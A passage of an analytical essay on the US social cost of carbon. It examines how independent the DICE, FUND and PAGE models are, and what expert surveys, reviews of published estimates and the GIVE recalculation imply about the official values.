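The IWG gave the three models the same emissions and climate sensitivity but left most of their climate equations unchanged. *On the physics of three integrated assessment models* (Calel and Stainforth, 2017) tested the part of each model that calculates temperature. It used identical paths for forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, so that differences in the models' economies and carbon cycles could not affect the result.

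With each model's most likely settings, the projections for 2100 differed by up to 0.39°C, and by 2300 the gap reached 1.61°C in the scenario with the highest emissions. In that scenario, with Nordhaus's damage function and a 5 percent discount rate, the gap amounted to about $6 trillion in damage, roughly a tenth of the average. In other cases the difference in damage exceeded half of the average. Calel and Stainforth accept that the discount rate and the damage function may matter more, but differences of this size are too large to ignore.

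The temperature equations in the three models look unrelated, but Calel and Stainforth showed that they come from just two simple climate models. FUND and PAGE use the simpler one, which treats the planet as a single box:

C × dT/dt = F − λT

Here T is warming and F is the forcing. C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the planet by a degree, and λ is the rate at which a warmer planet sheds heat to space. DICE adds a second box for the deep ocean, which slowly draws heat away from the surface.

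When Calel and Stainforth gave FUND and PAGE the same physical values, the two models produced almost identical temperatures. DICE still projected slower warming after the first few decades, but nearly all of that gap disappeared when they also adjusted DICE to cancel the changing effect of its deep ocean. Most of the original disagreement therefore came from the numbers the modelers chose, and much less from different theories of the climate.

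Those numbers were also all higher than the central estimate in the study that Calel and Stainforth used as a benchmark. Warming the planet by a degree takes between 1.4 and 1.7 billion joules per square meter in the three models, compared with about 0.8 billion in the benchmark's central estimate. A higher heat capacity delays warming, and so delays damage. The benchmark's range runs from 0.1 to 2.05 billion joules, so the models could be right. But if its central estimate is roughly correct, all three models set heat capacity too high, and averaging them would not remove the error.

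Calel and Stainforth also found large changes between versions of the same model. Nordhaus cut the transfer of heat to the deep ocean by 70 percent between DICE-2010 and DICE-2013, and Calel and Stainforth could find no physical explanation for the cut. In FUND, the time the climate takes to respond to forcing fell from 66 to 44 years, close to the figure of about 43 years that DICE-2010's equations imply. Both teams may have been following the same science, and nothing shows that one copied the other. But someone who compared only the later versions would find an agreement that had not existed a few years earlier.

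The National Academies reached a similar conclusion in 2017 by comparing the three models' equations with those of FaIR, a simple climate model that Nordhaus later borrowed from. The committee found that each model's climate component was a special case of FaIR, with some settings changed or switched off. In DICE, for example, warming had no effect on how much carbon dioxide the land and oceans absorbed. FUND and PAGE left out the slow part of the temperature response. The committee warned against treating the resulting differences as scientific uncertainty.

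Some differences between the models were practical and unrelated to beliefs about climate change, such as when each model added the extra pulse of carbon dioxide. DICE spread the pulse over the decade around the chosen year and FUND over the decade that followed it. PAGE, which has longer time steps, spread it over the decades before and after. Shifting emissions by a few years changes when the extra warming arrives and how heavily its damage is discounted.

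For evidence from model runs, the committee relied on a 2014 assessment by Steven Rose and others at EPRI. When Rose's team gave the three models the same emissions, the models produced significantly different carbon dioxide concentrations and temperatures by 2100. The extra warming from a pulse of emissions also differed in size and timing. FUND responded least to a change in emissions or climate sensitivity, partly because of a rule that makes the climate respond more slowly when it is more sensitive. PAGE had no such rule and produced more warming on average and a wider range of results. The extreme values in the IWG's shared distribution of climate sensitivity therefore had much less effect in FUND than in PAGE.

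### Where model differences matter most

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, by Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, compared six models: DICE, FUND and the larger GCAM, IGSM, MERGE and WITCH. Nordhaus created DICE and co-author David Anthoff worked on FUND, so makers of two of the three federal SCC models took part. According to the paper, the IWG's work was the only earlier published attempt to quantify uncertainty across several such models.

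Gillingham and colleagues wanted to know whether results varied more because of the choice of model or because of uncertain inputs that every model needs. The inputs they chose were population growth, growth in output per person and climate sensitivity. Each team ran its model 125 times, once for every combination of five values of each input. Gillingham and colleagues then fitted a simple equation to each model's results to estimate what the model would produce for a million random draws of the inputs.

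The table compares the standard deviation of the six models' average results with the total standard deviation, which also includes variation from the uncertain inputs.

| Result | Spread between models, as a share of total spread |
|---|---|
| Economic output in 2100 | 14 percent |
| Carbon dioxide concentration in 2100 | 24 percent |
| Temperature in 2100 | 26 percent |
| Emissions in 2100 | 38 percent |
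| Climate damage in 2100 (three models) | 45 percent |
| SCC in 2020 (three models) | 80 percent |

According to the abstract, uncertainty about the inputs mattered more than differences between models. This holds for every result in the table except the SCC, the one that US officials needed. Differences between models account for about 64 percent of the variance in the SCC but only about 7 percent of the variance in temperature.

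The median SCC for 2020, in 2005 dollars, was $18 in DICE, $15 in WITCH and $2 in FUND. The similar values from DICE and WITCH are not fully independent evidence against FUND's, because both models use much the same quadratic damage function and Nordhaus influenced both. *Organising Policy-Relevant Knowledge for Climate Action*, a history by Cointe, Cassen and Nadaï based partly on interviews with modelers, describes WITCH as "a spin-off, essentially" in the tradition of Nordhaus's RICE, the regional version of DICE.

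The 80 percent figure needs some caution because only three models produced an SCC, and PAGE was not one of them. The study also left out uncertainty about damage because half of the models had no damage function. If each modeler had tested a range of damage functions, the uncertainty within each model would have been larger and the share due to model differences probably smaller. Differences in discounting may also explain some of the gap. But the broad result fits the IWG's figures, in which PAGE and FUND were far apart despite their shared inputs.

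The models' close agreement on temperature is less reassuring than it looks. With their modelers' standard settings, all six projected warming of about 3.75 to 4.25°C by 2100. Gillingham and colleagues suggest that the modelers had met in earlier comparison projects and may have revised their models to give similar results. The models agreed less when the teams changed the climate sensitivity. An extra degree of sensitivity raised the temperature in 2100 two and a half times as much in the most responsive model as in the least.

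Many of the models also used the same population forecasts, so their population figures differed far less than the real uncertainty warranted, and an error in those forecasts would shift all of their projections at once. Treating the spread between the six models as the full uncertainty in 2100 temperature would understate it by a factor of almost four.

### What agreement and disagreement show

Agreement between models is good evidence only if the modelers could easily have reached different answers. In the IWG's 2010 results, DICE and PAGE gave almost the same SCC at a 3 percent discount rate, $28 and $30. After the 2013 update, PAGE's estimate was nearly 80 percent higher than DICE's. Because one round of revisions separated the two so far, their earlier agreement probably did not reflect strong independent evidence.

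Disagreement between the models is better evidence that the teams were independent. FUND's low estimates make it hard to argue that Tol and Anthoff simply followed Nordhaus. They kept the early benefits of warming in their model even when their results were well below everyone else's. A tightly coordinated group would probably have produced more similar estimates.

But modelers can disagree strongly and still share an error. If all three models left out the same kind of harm, all three estimates would be too low, however far apart they were. The teams drew on overlapping damage estimates from the 1990s, and Hope calibrated PAGE09 partly on the other two models. Some of the disagreement also came from arbitrary details, such as the timing of the emissions pulse, that provide no additional evidence.

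The three models therefore probably provided the equivalent of more than one independent estimate of damage, but fewer than three. For temperature, they were closer to a single estimate, because their equations were so similar and their heat capacities were all on the high side.

### Who supplies the climate panel's evidence

Other studies of independence count people. The main ones examine the IPCC's reports on mitigation (ways to cut emissions). Critics often cite these studies in arguments about small groups of modelers, but the IAMs in those reports are mostly process-based, so the studies can't show whether the makers of DICE, FUND and PAGE were independent of one another.

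Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024), in *Past peak prominence*, analyzed all 33,585 references in the IPCC's six mitigation reports. They listed 185 IAM researchers, partly from the most cited names and partly by asking modeling teams to name their principal researchers. On average, 10.2 percent of references had at least one of these people as an author. They estimate that IAM research makes up only 1 to 5 percent of the academic literature on mitigation.

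On average, just twelve researchers wrote or co-wrote more than half of the IAM research in each report. The average hides a steady rise:

| Mitigation report | Researchers behind more than half of the IAM references | Share of them who also helped write the report |
|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | 1 | 0 percent |
| Second (1995) | 5 | 60 percent |
| Third (2001) | 10 | 100 percent |
| Fourth (2007) | 13 | 92 percent |
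| Fifth (2014) | 21 | 76 percent |
| Sixth (2022) | 23 | 83 percent |

The early figures are the least reliable, because modelers did some of the work for the first report inside the IPCC process and may never have published it separately. The method also counts every publication by a listed researcher as IAM research, even papers on other subjects. Papers from large comparison projects can have dozens of authors, so a researcher named on many papers did not necessarily do most of the work. Even so, there is convincing overall evidence that most of the researchers worked in a few Western countries and that most belonged to the teams behind GCAM, IMAGE, MESSAGE and REMIND.

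Gusheva and colleagues also studied the summaries for policymakers, the short documents that governments approve line by line. From the third report to the sixth, chapters in which IAM research supplied more than a fifth of the references made up 14.4 percent of the full reports on average but received 28.8 percent of the citations in the summaries.

This is weaker evidence of IAM influence than it appears. A chapter can count as IAM-heavy even if nearly four-fifths of its references come from other fields, and a summary that cites the chapter may be drawing on those. In each of the last two reports, only one chapter passed the threshold. Gusheva and colleagues themselves offer some other explanations: chapters near the front of a report get more time in the negotiations, and a global summary naturally favors global results.

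IAM research also made up a smaller share of the references in the sixth report than in the fifth. It supplied more than a tenth of the references in over 60 percent of the fifth report's chapters, but in only 20 percent of the sixth's. The number of IAM references still rose, but references to work from other fields rose faster. Gusheva and colleagues think this most likely happened because IAM research had become a smaller part of the mitigation literature, not because of anything the IPCC did.

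Hughes and Paterson (2017), in *Narrowing the climate field*, examined all of the fifth report's mitigation authors, not only its modelers. Using CVs, citations and co-authorship records, they identified 44 dominant authors in a writing team of 279. The 38 people with more than 15 papers cited in the report accounted for 53 percent of its citations to its own authors' work. Another 71 members had none of their own research cited, and most of them came from poorer countries.

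Experience was a large advantage. According to the IPCC, 73 percent of the fifth report's authors were new to its work, but only 32 percent of the 44 were. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research center in Austria, also stood out. Of the 44, 34 had worked there or written a paper with someone who had.

Hughes and Paterson argue that the IPCC shapes the research it is supposed to assess. At the authors' first meeting, organizers asked each chapter team to look for gaps in the literature and consider how to fill them before the deadline. The team for the chapter on farming and forests then published a joint article, which the report cited. Four of the chapter's 17 authors had no other work cited in it. Filling gaps is a sensible use of experts' time, but it meant that the team was judging evidence it had produced for the report.

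### Why the same groups kept doing the work

Cointe, Cassen and Nadaï explain how the modelers reached this position. They interviewed 15 modelers and other experts, and one of the three had worked in a French modeling team since 2008, so their account is partly an insider's. For its early emission scenarios, the IPCC used the two main IAMs then running, one from the EPA and one from a Dutch public institute. The next set, published in 2000, came from six models.

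In 2006 the IPCC decided to stop producing scenarios itself and leave the task to researchers. Modelers had lobbied for this. One told Cointe and colleagues that the modelers had convinced Rajendra Pachauri, who led the IPCC, that they could do the job, although he worried that they had no funding. A few of them agreed overnight to found the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium, which still coordinates the field.

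This history suggests a practical reason for the concentration. The IPCC needed worldwide emission paths to 2100 by a deadline, in a form that climate scientists could use, and few groups had the large, working model required to provide them. Gusheva and colleagues, who are much more critical of the modelers, also cite earlier research suggesting that no other field had combined its findings for policymakers so systematically.

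The shortage of alternatives is a better explanation for the early years than for the later ones, because the IPCC helped cause the shortage once it had organized its work around IAMs. By the fifth report, 30 models had contributed 1,184 scenarios, and 11 of them supplied 966. About 95 percent of the scenarios came from organized comparison projects, in which many teams ran the same set of cases. The consortium designed the standard format for submitting results. Critics say that by the sixth report this format made it hard for other kinds of models to contribute.

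Regular comparison taught teams how the other models worked and led them to document their own more carefully and put many of their results in public databases. It also made the models more alike. One modeler complained to Cointe and colleagues of "group thinking", and others said that shared projects rewarded teams for answering the same questions instead of developing what was distinctive about their models. European Union funding had a similar effect because it directed many teams to study the same temperature targets. These accounts fit Gillingham and colleagues' suspicion that repeated comparisons had pulled the models' standard projections together.

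None of this shows that the IPCC's conclusions were biased. Specialized fields often have a small core of prolific researchers who know one another, and they may be right. To demonstrate bias, a critic would have to show that the group's results lean in one direction, for example by comparing them with outsiders' results or with later events. Gusheva and colleagues suggest that the reliance on IAMs may have led policymakers to favor carbon prices and bioenergy with carbon capture over other solutions. This is plausible, but they counted references and did not test whether a more varied group of researchers would have reached different conclusions.

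The process-based modelers affected the federal SCC in one way, through the IWG's five scenarios from Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum. The forum has organized model comparisons since the 1970s and is one of the field's central institutions. One team leader told Cointe and colleagues that taking part in its projects is "a matter of pedigree".

The scenarios matter because growth in output per person was by far the most influential of the three inputs that Gillingham and colleagues tested. They also called it the least carefully studied of the three, and based their own range on complete answers from only 13 economists. If economic growth was wrong in the five Stanford scenarios, the same error was in DICE, FUND and PAGE, whatever their makers thought about climate damage.

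## Surveys of experts and reviews of published estimates

Comparing DICE, FUND and PAGE can't reveal an error that all three share. Economists and scientists outside the modeling teams might notice one, provided their own estimates don't come from the same models. Researchers have surveyed such experts about climate damage, discount rates and, more recently, the SCC itself.

### Nineteen people on the cost of warming

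Nordhaus interviewed 19 people, including himself, for the best-known early survey, *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus 1994). He described them as ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers. He asked how much world output would fall with 3°C of warming by 2090, with 6°C by 2175 and with 6°C by 2090, and 18 of them answered.

For 3°C by 2090, the best guesses ran from no loss to 21 percent of output, with a median of 1.9 percent and a mean of 3.6 percent. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, list every answer and give these averages by discipline:

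| Group | Loss at 3°C by 2090 | Loss at 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0 percent | 38.5 percent |
| Environmental economists | 6.6 percent | 13.3 percent |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5 percent | 3.9 percent |
| All 18 | 3.6 percent | 10.4 percent |

The gap between natural scientists and mainstream economists is large, but the natural scientists' average comes from two people, who guessed 5 and 21 percent. A third scientist refused to answer, and Keen and colleagues quote that scientist's objection that average temperature is "an extremely poor surrogate for a description of the climatic conditions". They also describe the natural scientists' estimates as 30 times the economists'. That ratio seems to come from a passage about calamitous outcomes, because the average best guesses at 3°C differ by a factor of about nine.

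The survey gives mixed evidence on whether DICE differed from expert opinion. Twelve of the 18 respondents expected a larger loss at 3°C than the 1.3 percent in the original DICE. But the version that the IWG used in 2010 put the loss at 2.5 percent, which was higher than 13 of the 18 estimates. DICE was therefore close to the typical estimate, but far below the highest ones.

When Nordhaus used the survey to test DICE, he dropped the three highest and three lowest estimates, a standard way to limit the influence of outliers. This removed the survey's only two natural scientists. At 3°C of warming, the trimming lowers the average estimated loss from 3.6 to 1.8 percent.

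Roughgarden and Schneider turned the low, middle and high estimates of all respondents into probability distributions, combined them and ran DICE 1,000 times with damage functions drawn from the result. The optimal carbon tax for 1995 was about $1.40 per ton of carbon dioxide in the original DICE. In their runs, the median was about $6, the mean $11 and the 95th percentile $53. The survey's higher average damage accounted for only about a third of the gap between the original tax and the mean. The rest arose because severe damage raises the optimal tax by much more than mild damage lowers it.

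Schneider was one of the 19 experts Nordhaus surveyed, so he was not a neutral reader of the survey. But by 1999 he and Roughgarden had shown that a model run on best guesses could match the typical expert's view and still produce a tax far too low to reflect the full range of the group's views.

### What economists say about the discount rate

Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists what interest rate, after inflation, should be used to analyze climate policy, and published the results in 2001. Their answers ranged from −3 to 27 percent, with a median of 3 percent and a mean of 4 percent. He did not ask for reasons, so a respondent who favored 4 percent might have been thinking of bond yields, stock returns or ethics.

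Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, questioned a narrower group in more detail. In 2014 they wrote to 627 experts who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. They asked each for a single discount rate for public projects that affect later generations, the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending, and values for the parts of the Ramsey formula, and 185 of them replied with numbers.

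The median recommendation was 2 percent and the mean was 2.3 percent; answers ranged from 0 to 10 percent. A rate of 2 percent was acceptable to 77 percent of the experts, more than any other rate. About 58 percent could accept Stern's 1.4 percent, and 31 percent could accept Nordhaus's 4.5 percent.

The experts agreed much less about how to reach 2 percent. For impatience, the most common answer was zero, but the mean was 1.1 percent and the highest answer was 8 percent. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's numbers into the Ramsey formula, the median result was 3 percent. Only 36 experts recommended the rate the formula gave for their numbers, and 97 recommended a lower one. Some explained that future growth is uncertain or that nature will become scarcer and therefore more valuable. Most experts thought both ethics and market returns should influence the rate, although they gave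 ethics more weight.

The IWG's three rates, 2.5, 3 and 5 percent, were all above this median of 2 percent. But Drupp and colleagues asked for a risk-free rate, which applies to benefits already adjusted for risk, while the IWG discounted average damage without that adjustment. If climate damage rises and falls with the economy, it needs a higher discount rate, so an expert could recommend 2 percent in the survey and 3 percent for the IWG's calculation without contradiction.

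The most senior specialists also gave higher answers. Among 11 members of a panel that had advised the EPA on discounting, the median was 3 percent, the same as the IWG's central rate. Eleven people are too few to outweigh 185, but their answers make it hard to call 3 percent a fringe choice. The IWG's upper rate of 5 percent is harder to defend, since at least half of the experts would accept no rate above 3.5 percent.

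### Newer surveys on damage and the SCC

Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan conducted two larger surveys for the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University that supports strong climate policy. The first (Howard and Sylvan 2015) invited 1,103 economists who had published on climate change in highly ranked journals, and 365 completed it. On average, they expected 3°C of warming to cut world GDP by about 10 percent, roughly four times the loss in DICE-2013R. Forty-six percent favored a declining rate for discounting effects on later generations. Respondents ranked the government's approach, a constant rate based on markets, as the least desirable.

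Howard and Sylvan (2016) suggested using experts' survey answers to set the uncertain parameters in the government's models. This would base the damage estimates on more people's judgment while keeping the models' account of how emissions cause warming.

The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) invited 2,169 economists to take part in the second survey, and 738 did. Their median estimate was a loss of about 5 percent of GDP by 2075 if warming continued on its current path. This was lower than the first survey's estimate, even though PreventionWeb's *Gauging economic consensus on climate change* reports that respondents were more alarmed than five years earlier. Much of the difference probably comes from reporting the median instead of the average, which a few very high answers can pull up.

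Robert Pindyck, the MIT economist who had called the damage functions ad hoc, wanted to replace the models entirely. Pindyck (2018), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, describes a survey that he emailed in 2016 to 6,833 authors of highly cited work on climate change. About 1,000 responded, and about 600 gave usable answers. He asked for the probability that, without further climate policy, warming would cut world GDP in 2066 by at least 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent. He also asked how fast emissions would have to fall to prevent a loss of 20 percent or more. From the answers he calculated an average SCC:

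average SCC = present value of the losses avoided / present value of the tons cut

Both terms refer to a program that rules out losses of 20 percent or more. The results varied widely, even though Pindyck used a 3 percent discount rate for every individual calculation:

| Group | Average SCC per ton of carbon dioxide | Most likely GDP loss in 2066 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | $174 | 8.6 percent |
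| Climate scientists | $316 | 12.1 percent |
| All respondents | $291 | 10.8 percent |

Pindyck fitted curves to the whole group's answers and found about a 26 percent chance of losing at least a fifth of GDP by 2066. Respondents who were more confident in their probabilities thought extreme losses less likely, and their answers gave an SCC of $108 to $138. Removing more outliers lowered this to between $80 and $100, still at least twice the official figure of about $40.

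The IWG also used 3 percent, so the discount rate can't explain this gap. Part of the gap may arise because Pindyck measured the average benefit per ton of a very large emissions cut that prevents a catastrophe, while the IWG measured the harm from one more ton. His survey is good evidence that many researchers fear large losses, but weaker evidence that the official figure should have been $100 or $300.

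Pindyck's survey also suggests that disciplines differ less than Nordhaus's 1994 survey implied. The climate scientists' estimate of the most likely loss was about 1.4 times the economists', compared with nine times in Nordhaus's survey. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because Pindyck asked about losses at a given date and Nordhaus asked about losses at a given amount of warming. But Pindyck's ratio is based on answers from more than 300 people, while Nordhaus's included two natural scientists.

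### Who answers, and what they have read

Most people who receive these surveys ignore them:

| Survey | Invited | Usable answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drupp and colleagues, 2014 | 627 | 185 | 30 percent |
| Howard and Sylvan, 2015 | 1,103 | 365 | 33 percent |
| Pindyck, 2016 | 6,833 | About 600 | 9 percent |
| Howard and Sylvan, 2021 | 2,169 | 738 | 34 percent |

So many experts did not answer the survey by Drupp and colleagues that the true share who could accept a 2 percent discount rate is, in principle, very uncertain. About 140 respondents could accept that rate. The true share would be about 22 percent if everyone who didn't answer would have rejected it, and about 93 percent if they would all have accepted it.

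Neither extreme is likely, because when Drupp and colleagues went back to 60 randomly chosen people who had not replied, the 14 who gave numbers also had a median of 2 percent. Europeans were overrepresented among the original respondents and favored lower rates than the others, 1.9 percent on average compared with 2.6 percent, which may have lowered the overall mean slightly. Pindyck's result is more vulnerable to nonresponse bias, because only 9 percent of the people he contacted gave usable answers.

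All of these surveys sampled people who had published on the subject. This makes sense for a technical question, but researchers who think climate change is a serious problem may be more likely to study it. The authors also come from few places. *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2024) sorted 323 papers on the SCC by their authors' countries. The United States supplied 46 percent and Britain 20 percent, while Africa and Latin America supplied none.

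Dong and his co-authors then compared the discounting experts with ordinary people in 76 countries, using a survey of attitudes to time and risk. Their version of FUND gave an SCC of about $6.50 per ton of carbon dioxide with the median expert's preferences and less than $3 with the median country's. They conclude that experts' values make published estimates too high. That conclusion is too strong, because how long people will wait for money is poor evidence of what they think society owes to people in 2200. The difference between countries and experts also largely disappeared when they calibrated the comparison using only Europe and North America.

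Nesje, Freeman and colleagues asked philosophers as well as economists about discounting. Philosophers have at least studied the ethical part of the question, which expertise in economics does not settle.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, is another problem. Pindyck told respondents that emissions growth might fall to about 2 percent a year without new policies, then asked for their own forecasts, which averaged 2.3 percent. He also reminded them that US GDP fell by 25 percent in the Great Depression and asked about losses of up to 50 percent, which may have made large losses seem more plausible.

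Respondents may also have anchored on numbers they had known for years, and Pindyck accepts that some may have based their answers on integrated assessment models. An economist who answers "2 percent of GDP" after reading Nordhaus adds little new evidence for that figure. Economists who expect a 10 percent loss are not repeating DICE, but they may have taken their estimate from another shared source.

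Surveys have also influenced reviews of damage estimates. The IPCC's 2014 review included the average from Nordhaus's survey of 18 people, a 3.6 percent loss at 3°C, as one of its estimates of climate damage. Some of those people had probably formed their opinions by reading earlier estimates, and later economists could then read the average of their opinions as another estimate.

### Averaging the published estimates

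Tol has repeatedly collected published SCC estimates. In 2008 NHTSA and the EPA took figures from one of his reviews. *Estimates of the social cost of carbon have increased over time* (Tol 2022) covers 5,905 estimates from 207 papers published before 2022, converted to 2010 dollars and 2010 emissions.

An unweighted average of these estimates would mean very little, since the highest is $107 million per ton of carbon. Tol excludes any estimate so high that a tax at that level would exceed the world's income, and gives less weight to those where the tax would require an implausibly large government. He also gives each paper the same total weight, because one paper alone reports 1,229 estimates. Within each paper, he gives more weight to the values its authors prefer.

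His main results use a third set of weights, for quality. An estimate earns a point for each of the following:

- It has passed peer review.
- It uses an emissions scenario.
- It measures the effect of a small extra amount of carbon dioxide.
- It lets vulnerability change as countries develop.
- It uses a new estimate of total damage.

These criteria are reasonable, although the one about vulnerability favors models built like Tol's own FUND. Only 3 percent of the estimates receive the last point, and the rest rely on existing damage estimates.

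Tol then treats each estimate as the most likely value in a wide distribution with a long upper tail, and adds the distributions together. This raises the overall average from about $49 to $139 per ton of carbon dioxide, so a good deal of the level comes from his view of the uncertainty. Comparisons over time are more informative. The table gives his averages in dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, by the rate of impatience that each estimate assumes:

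| Impatience | Published 2007–2013 | Published from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $122 | $525 |
| 1 percent | $123 | $93 |
| 2 percent | $53 | $359 |
| 3 percent | $9 | $40 |
| All estimates | $89 | $186 |

The paper's abstract gives a much larger rise for the highest rate, apparently a misprint. The estimates in three of the four rows more than quadruple. Tol concludes that estimates have risen because economists now use lower discount rates and because better studies have become more pessimistic about climate change.

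Published estimates probably rose, but it is unclear by how much. In Tol's linear regressions, the year of publication has no significant effect, and an upward trend appears only in some of his other tests. In almost any single model, less impatience means a higher SCC, yet in the table the recent average is nearly four times as high at 2 percent impatience as at 1 percent. The papers behind the two rows must therefore differ in other ways, and a rise over time could also reflect a change in which models people published.

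Repeated use of a few models distorts averages like these. Suppose eight papers use the same model and report an SCC of $40, while two papers with independent models report $100 and $120. The average of the ten papers is $54, but the average of the three models is $87. Giving each paper equal weight doesn't help, because eight of them share one damage estimate. If the shared model gave the highest value, the average would be too high instead.

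Tol takes the opposite view and treats each estimate as a vote, so his confidence in a result rises when a later paper repeats it. This is reasonable if the later author checked the damage function and chose it over others, but not if the author used DICE because its code was free and familiar. Howard and Sterner found extensive reuse in the damage literature, so the second case is probably common. Reuse can also exaggerate a trend. If one team revises a popular damage function upward, dozens of later estimates may rise without any further evidence.

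In 2024 Frances Moore and co-authors combined 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies with a survey of the studies' authors. The average published value for 2020 was $132 per ton of carbon dioxide after they removed extreme values. Respondents thought the published values were too low, partly because too few papers included features such as lasting damage to economic growth. Moore's team trained a statistical model on the published estimates and used it to predict what the estimates would be if the studies matched the experts' views on model structure and discounting. The mean rose to $283, with a 5 to 95 percent range of $32 to $874.

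This is the best available way to correct for the influence of a few popular models, because it gives weight to assumptions that experts consider important even if few papers use them. But the surveyed experts had written the papers, and the statistical model could be fitted only to existing estimates. If the studies that model lasting climate damage are wrong, giving them more weight makes the result less accurate.

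### Where the official values stood

In 2010 the IWG ignored the most worried experts, but its choices were close to the middle of surveyed opinion and published estimates. Its central discount rate of 3 percent equaled the median in Weitzman's poll, and the 2.5 percent loss at 3°C in its version of DICE was between the median and mean of Nordhaus's survey. Its central SCC of $21 per ton of carbon dioxide fell between the most common values in Tol's collection, which run from zero to about $14, and the collection's average of $49.

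By the middle of the decade, the official values were on the low side. The median discount rate in the survey by Drupp and colleagues was one percentage point below the government's central rate, Howard and Sylvan's respondents expected far more damage than DICE projected, and even Pindyck's most cautious calculation gave about twice the official SCC. The survey methods are weak, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the surveys used different questions and partly different samples, and all of them implied a higher SCC than the official one.

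The 2017 changes moved official policy further from expert opinion. Few discounting experts would accept a rate of 7 percent for effects on later generations. The $7 estimate at a 3 percent rate is harder to compare with the surveys, because it counted only damage within the United States and the surveys covered global damage. The 2021 interim value of $51 counted global damage again but kept the old discount rates, so it remained low.

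In 2023 the government's figures came much closer to these findings. OMB's new 2 percent discount rate matched the median recommendation of the discounting experts, and the EPA's SCC of $190 was near the average for economists in Pindyck's survey. The EPA's figure was well below Moore's mean of $283 but comfortably within her range. The 2025 instruction to assign no dollar value to most emissions has the least support, since the vast majority of the estimates Tol collected are above zero.

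## Independent recalculations and how long correction took

In the early 2020s, several teams recalculated the SCC with newer components. Their results show how far off the old federal values were and which part of the calculation contributed most to the error. Most of the teams followed a plan from a review the government requested in 2015.

### A plan to take the calculation apart

The IWG asked the National Academies to review its method in two phases, the first of which focused on climate sensitivity. In 2016 the committee advised against a quick update, partly because climate sensitivity was only one of several assumptions that strongly affected the result.

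The National Academies committee compared how long warming took to peak after a pulse of carbon dioxide in DICE, FUND and PAGE. The three models differed by decades, whereas warming in larger climate models peaked about ten years after the pulse. The experiments were not identical, so the committee proposed standard tests. In one, a modeler simulates emissions of 20 billion tons of carbon a year up to a set total, stops them, and compares the warming per ton with that in the larger models. Climate scientists routinely check their own models in such ways. Six years after the three models entered federal policy, the committee could find only a few limited comparisons of this kind that included them.

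The final report, in January 2017, recommended that the IWG "unbundle" the calculation, in the word that Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for new framework to estimate social costs of carbon* quotes. Instead of running three complete models and averaging the results, the government would build four modules:

- **Socioeconomics:** population, economic output and emissions.
- **Climate:** the warming and sea-level rise that those emissions cause.
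- **Damages:** the harm in dollars.
- **Discounting:** the present value of that harm, with a rate linked to economic growth.

Demographers could then improve the population forecasts, and climate scientists could improve the temperature equations, without rebuilding someone else's model. The National Academies also wanted modelers to publish their code and state which features came from evidence and which from judgment, but PAGE had met neither condition.

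Two months later, President Trump disbanded the IWG, so researchers outside the White House did most of the work.

### GIVE and the rise to $185

*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) presented the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator (GIVE), a model built to the committee's plan. The paper has 24 authors, compared with four people credited with DICE, FUND and PAGE combined. Some of the 24 were insiders, including David Anthoff, FUND's co-developer and the paper's last-named author, and others who worked at the EPA.

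The team projected population, economic growth and emissions by combining statistical models with surveys of experts, who allowed for future climate policy. These projections replaced the IWG's five scenarios, which Robert Kopp and Bryan Mignone had criticized in 2012. The temperature equations come from FaIR, the simple climate model that the National Academies had used as a benchmark. The team added up damage in four categories: deaths from heat and cold, farming, energy use in buildings, and sea-level rise.

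GIVE also brings back the Ramsey formula. Each of its 10,000 runs has its own growth path, and the discount rate is lower in runs where the economy grows slowly. The preferred version sets impatience (δ) at 0.2 percent and η at 1.24, which gives a starting rate of about 2 percent. The team chose these values to match the behavior of interest rates, so the low rate does not depend on Stern's ethical argument.

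The average SCC for a ton emitted in 2020 was $185, with a 5 to 95 percent range of $44 to $413. Rennert and colleagues traced the increase from DICE-2016R by changing one group of parts at a time:

| Version | SCC | Increase | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016R | $44 | | |
| New climate and socioeconomic modules, with a starting discount rate of 3 percent | $59 | $15 | 11 percent |
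| New damage functions | $80 | $21 | 15 percent |
| Starting discount rate of 2 percent | $185 | $105 | 74 percent |

The shares depend on the order of the steps, because each change multiplies the effect of the others. With DICE's old damage function and a 2 percent discount rate, GIVE produces an estimate of $152. If the team had changed the discount rate before the damage functions, discounting would have accounted for 66 percent of the increase and damages for 23 percent. The first step also includes a change in the discounting method, so its $15 does not come only from better climate science and growth forecasts.

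The new damage functions raised the SCC by 36 percent at a 3 percent discount rate and by 22 percent at 2 percent, which is less than one might expect from the criticism of the old ones. Nordhaus's curve was based on thin evidence, but it gave a result fairly close to that of a much larger team with newer studies.

That only partly supports his curve, because Nordhaus meant it to represent all damage, while GIVE leaves out labor productivity, conflict, migration and the loss of species. GIVE also provides little evidence about extreme warming. Its farming function comes from estimates for 1, 2 and 3°C, and its functions for deaths and energy are straight lines, so above 3°C the modelers are still extrapolating.

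Deaths account for $90 of GIVE's $185 estimate and farming for $84, while energy adds $9 and sea-level rise only $2. The sea-level figure is low partly because the model assumes that coastal communities foresee how far the sea will rise and choose the cheapest defense or retreat.

The figure for deaths depends on a value judgment. The team values a death in the United States in 2020 at about $10 million and adjusts this in proportion to income per person, so a death in a country with a tenth of US income per person counts a tenth as much. Giving every death the US value would raise the SCC.

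The farming estimate is much less certain, with a 5 to 95 percent range from a benefit of $23 to a loss of $263. It also still uses one figure from the older generation of models, taken from a 2002 paper by Tol, to project how farming shrinks as a share of a growing economy.

### The EPA's $190

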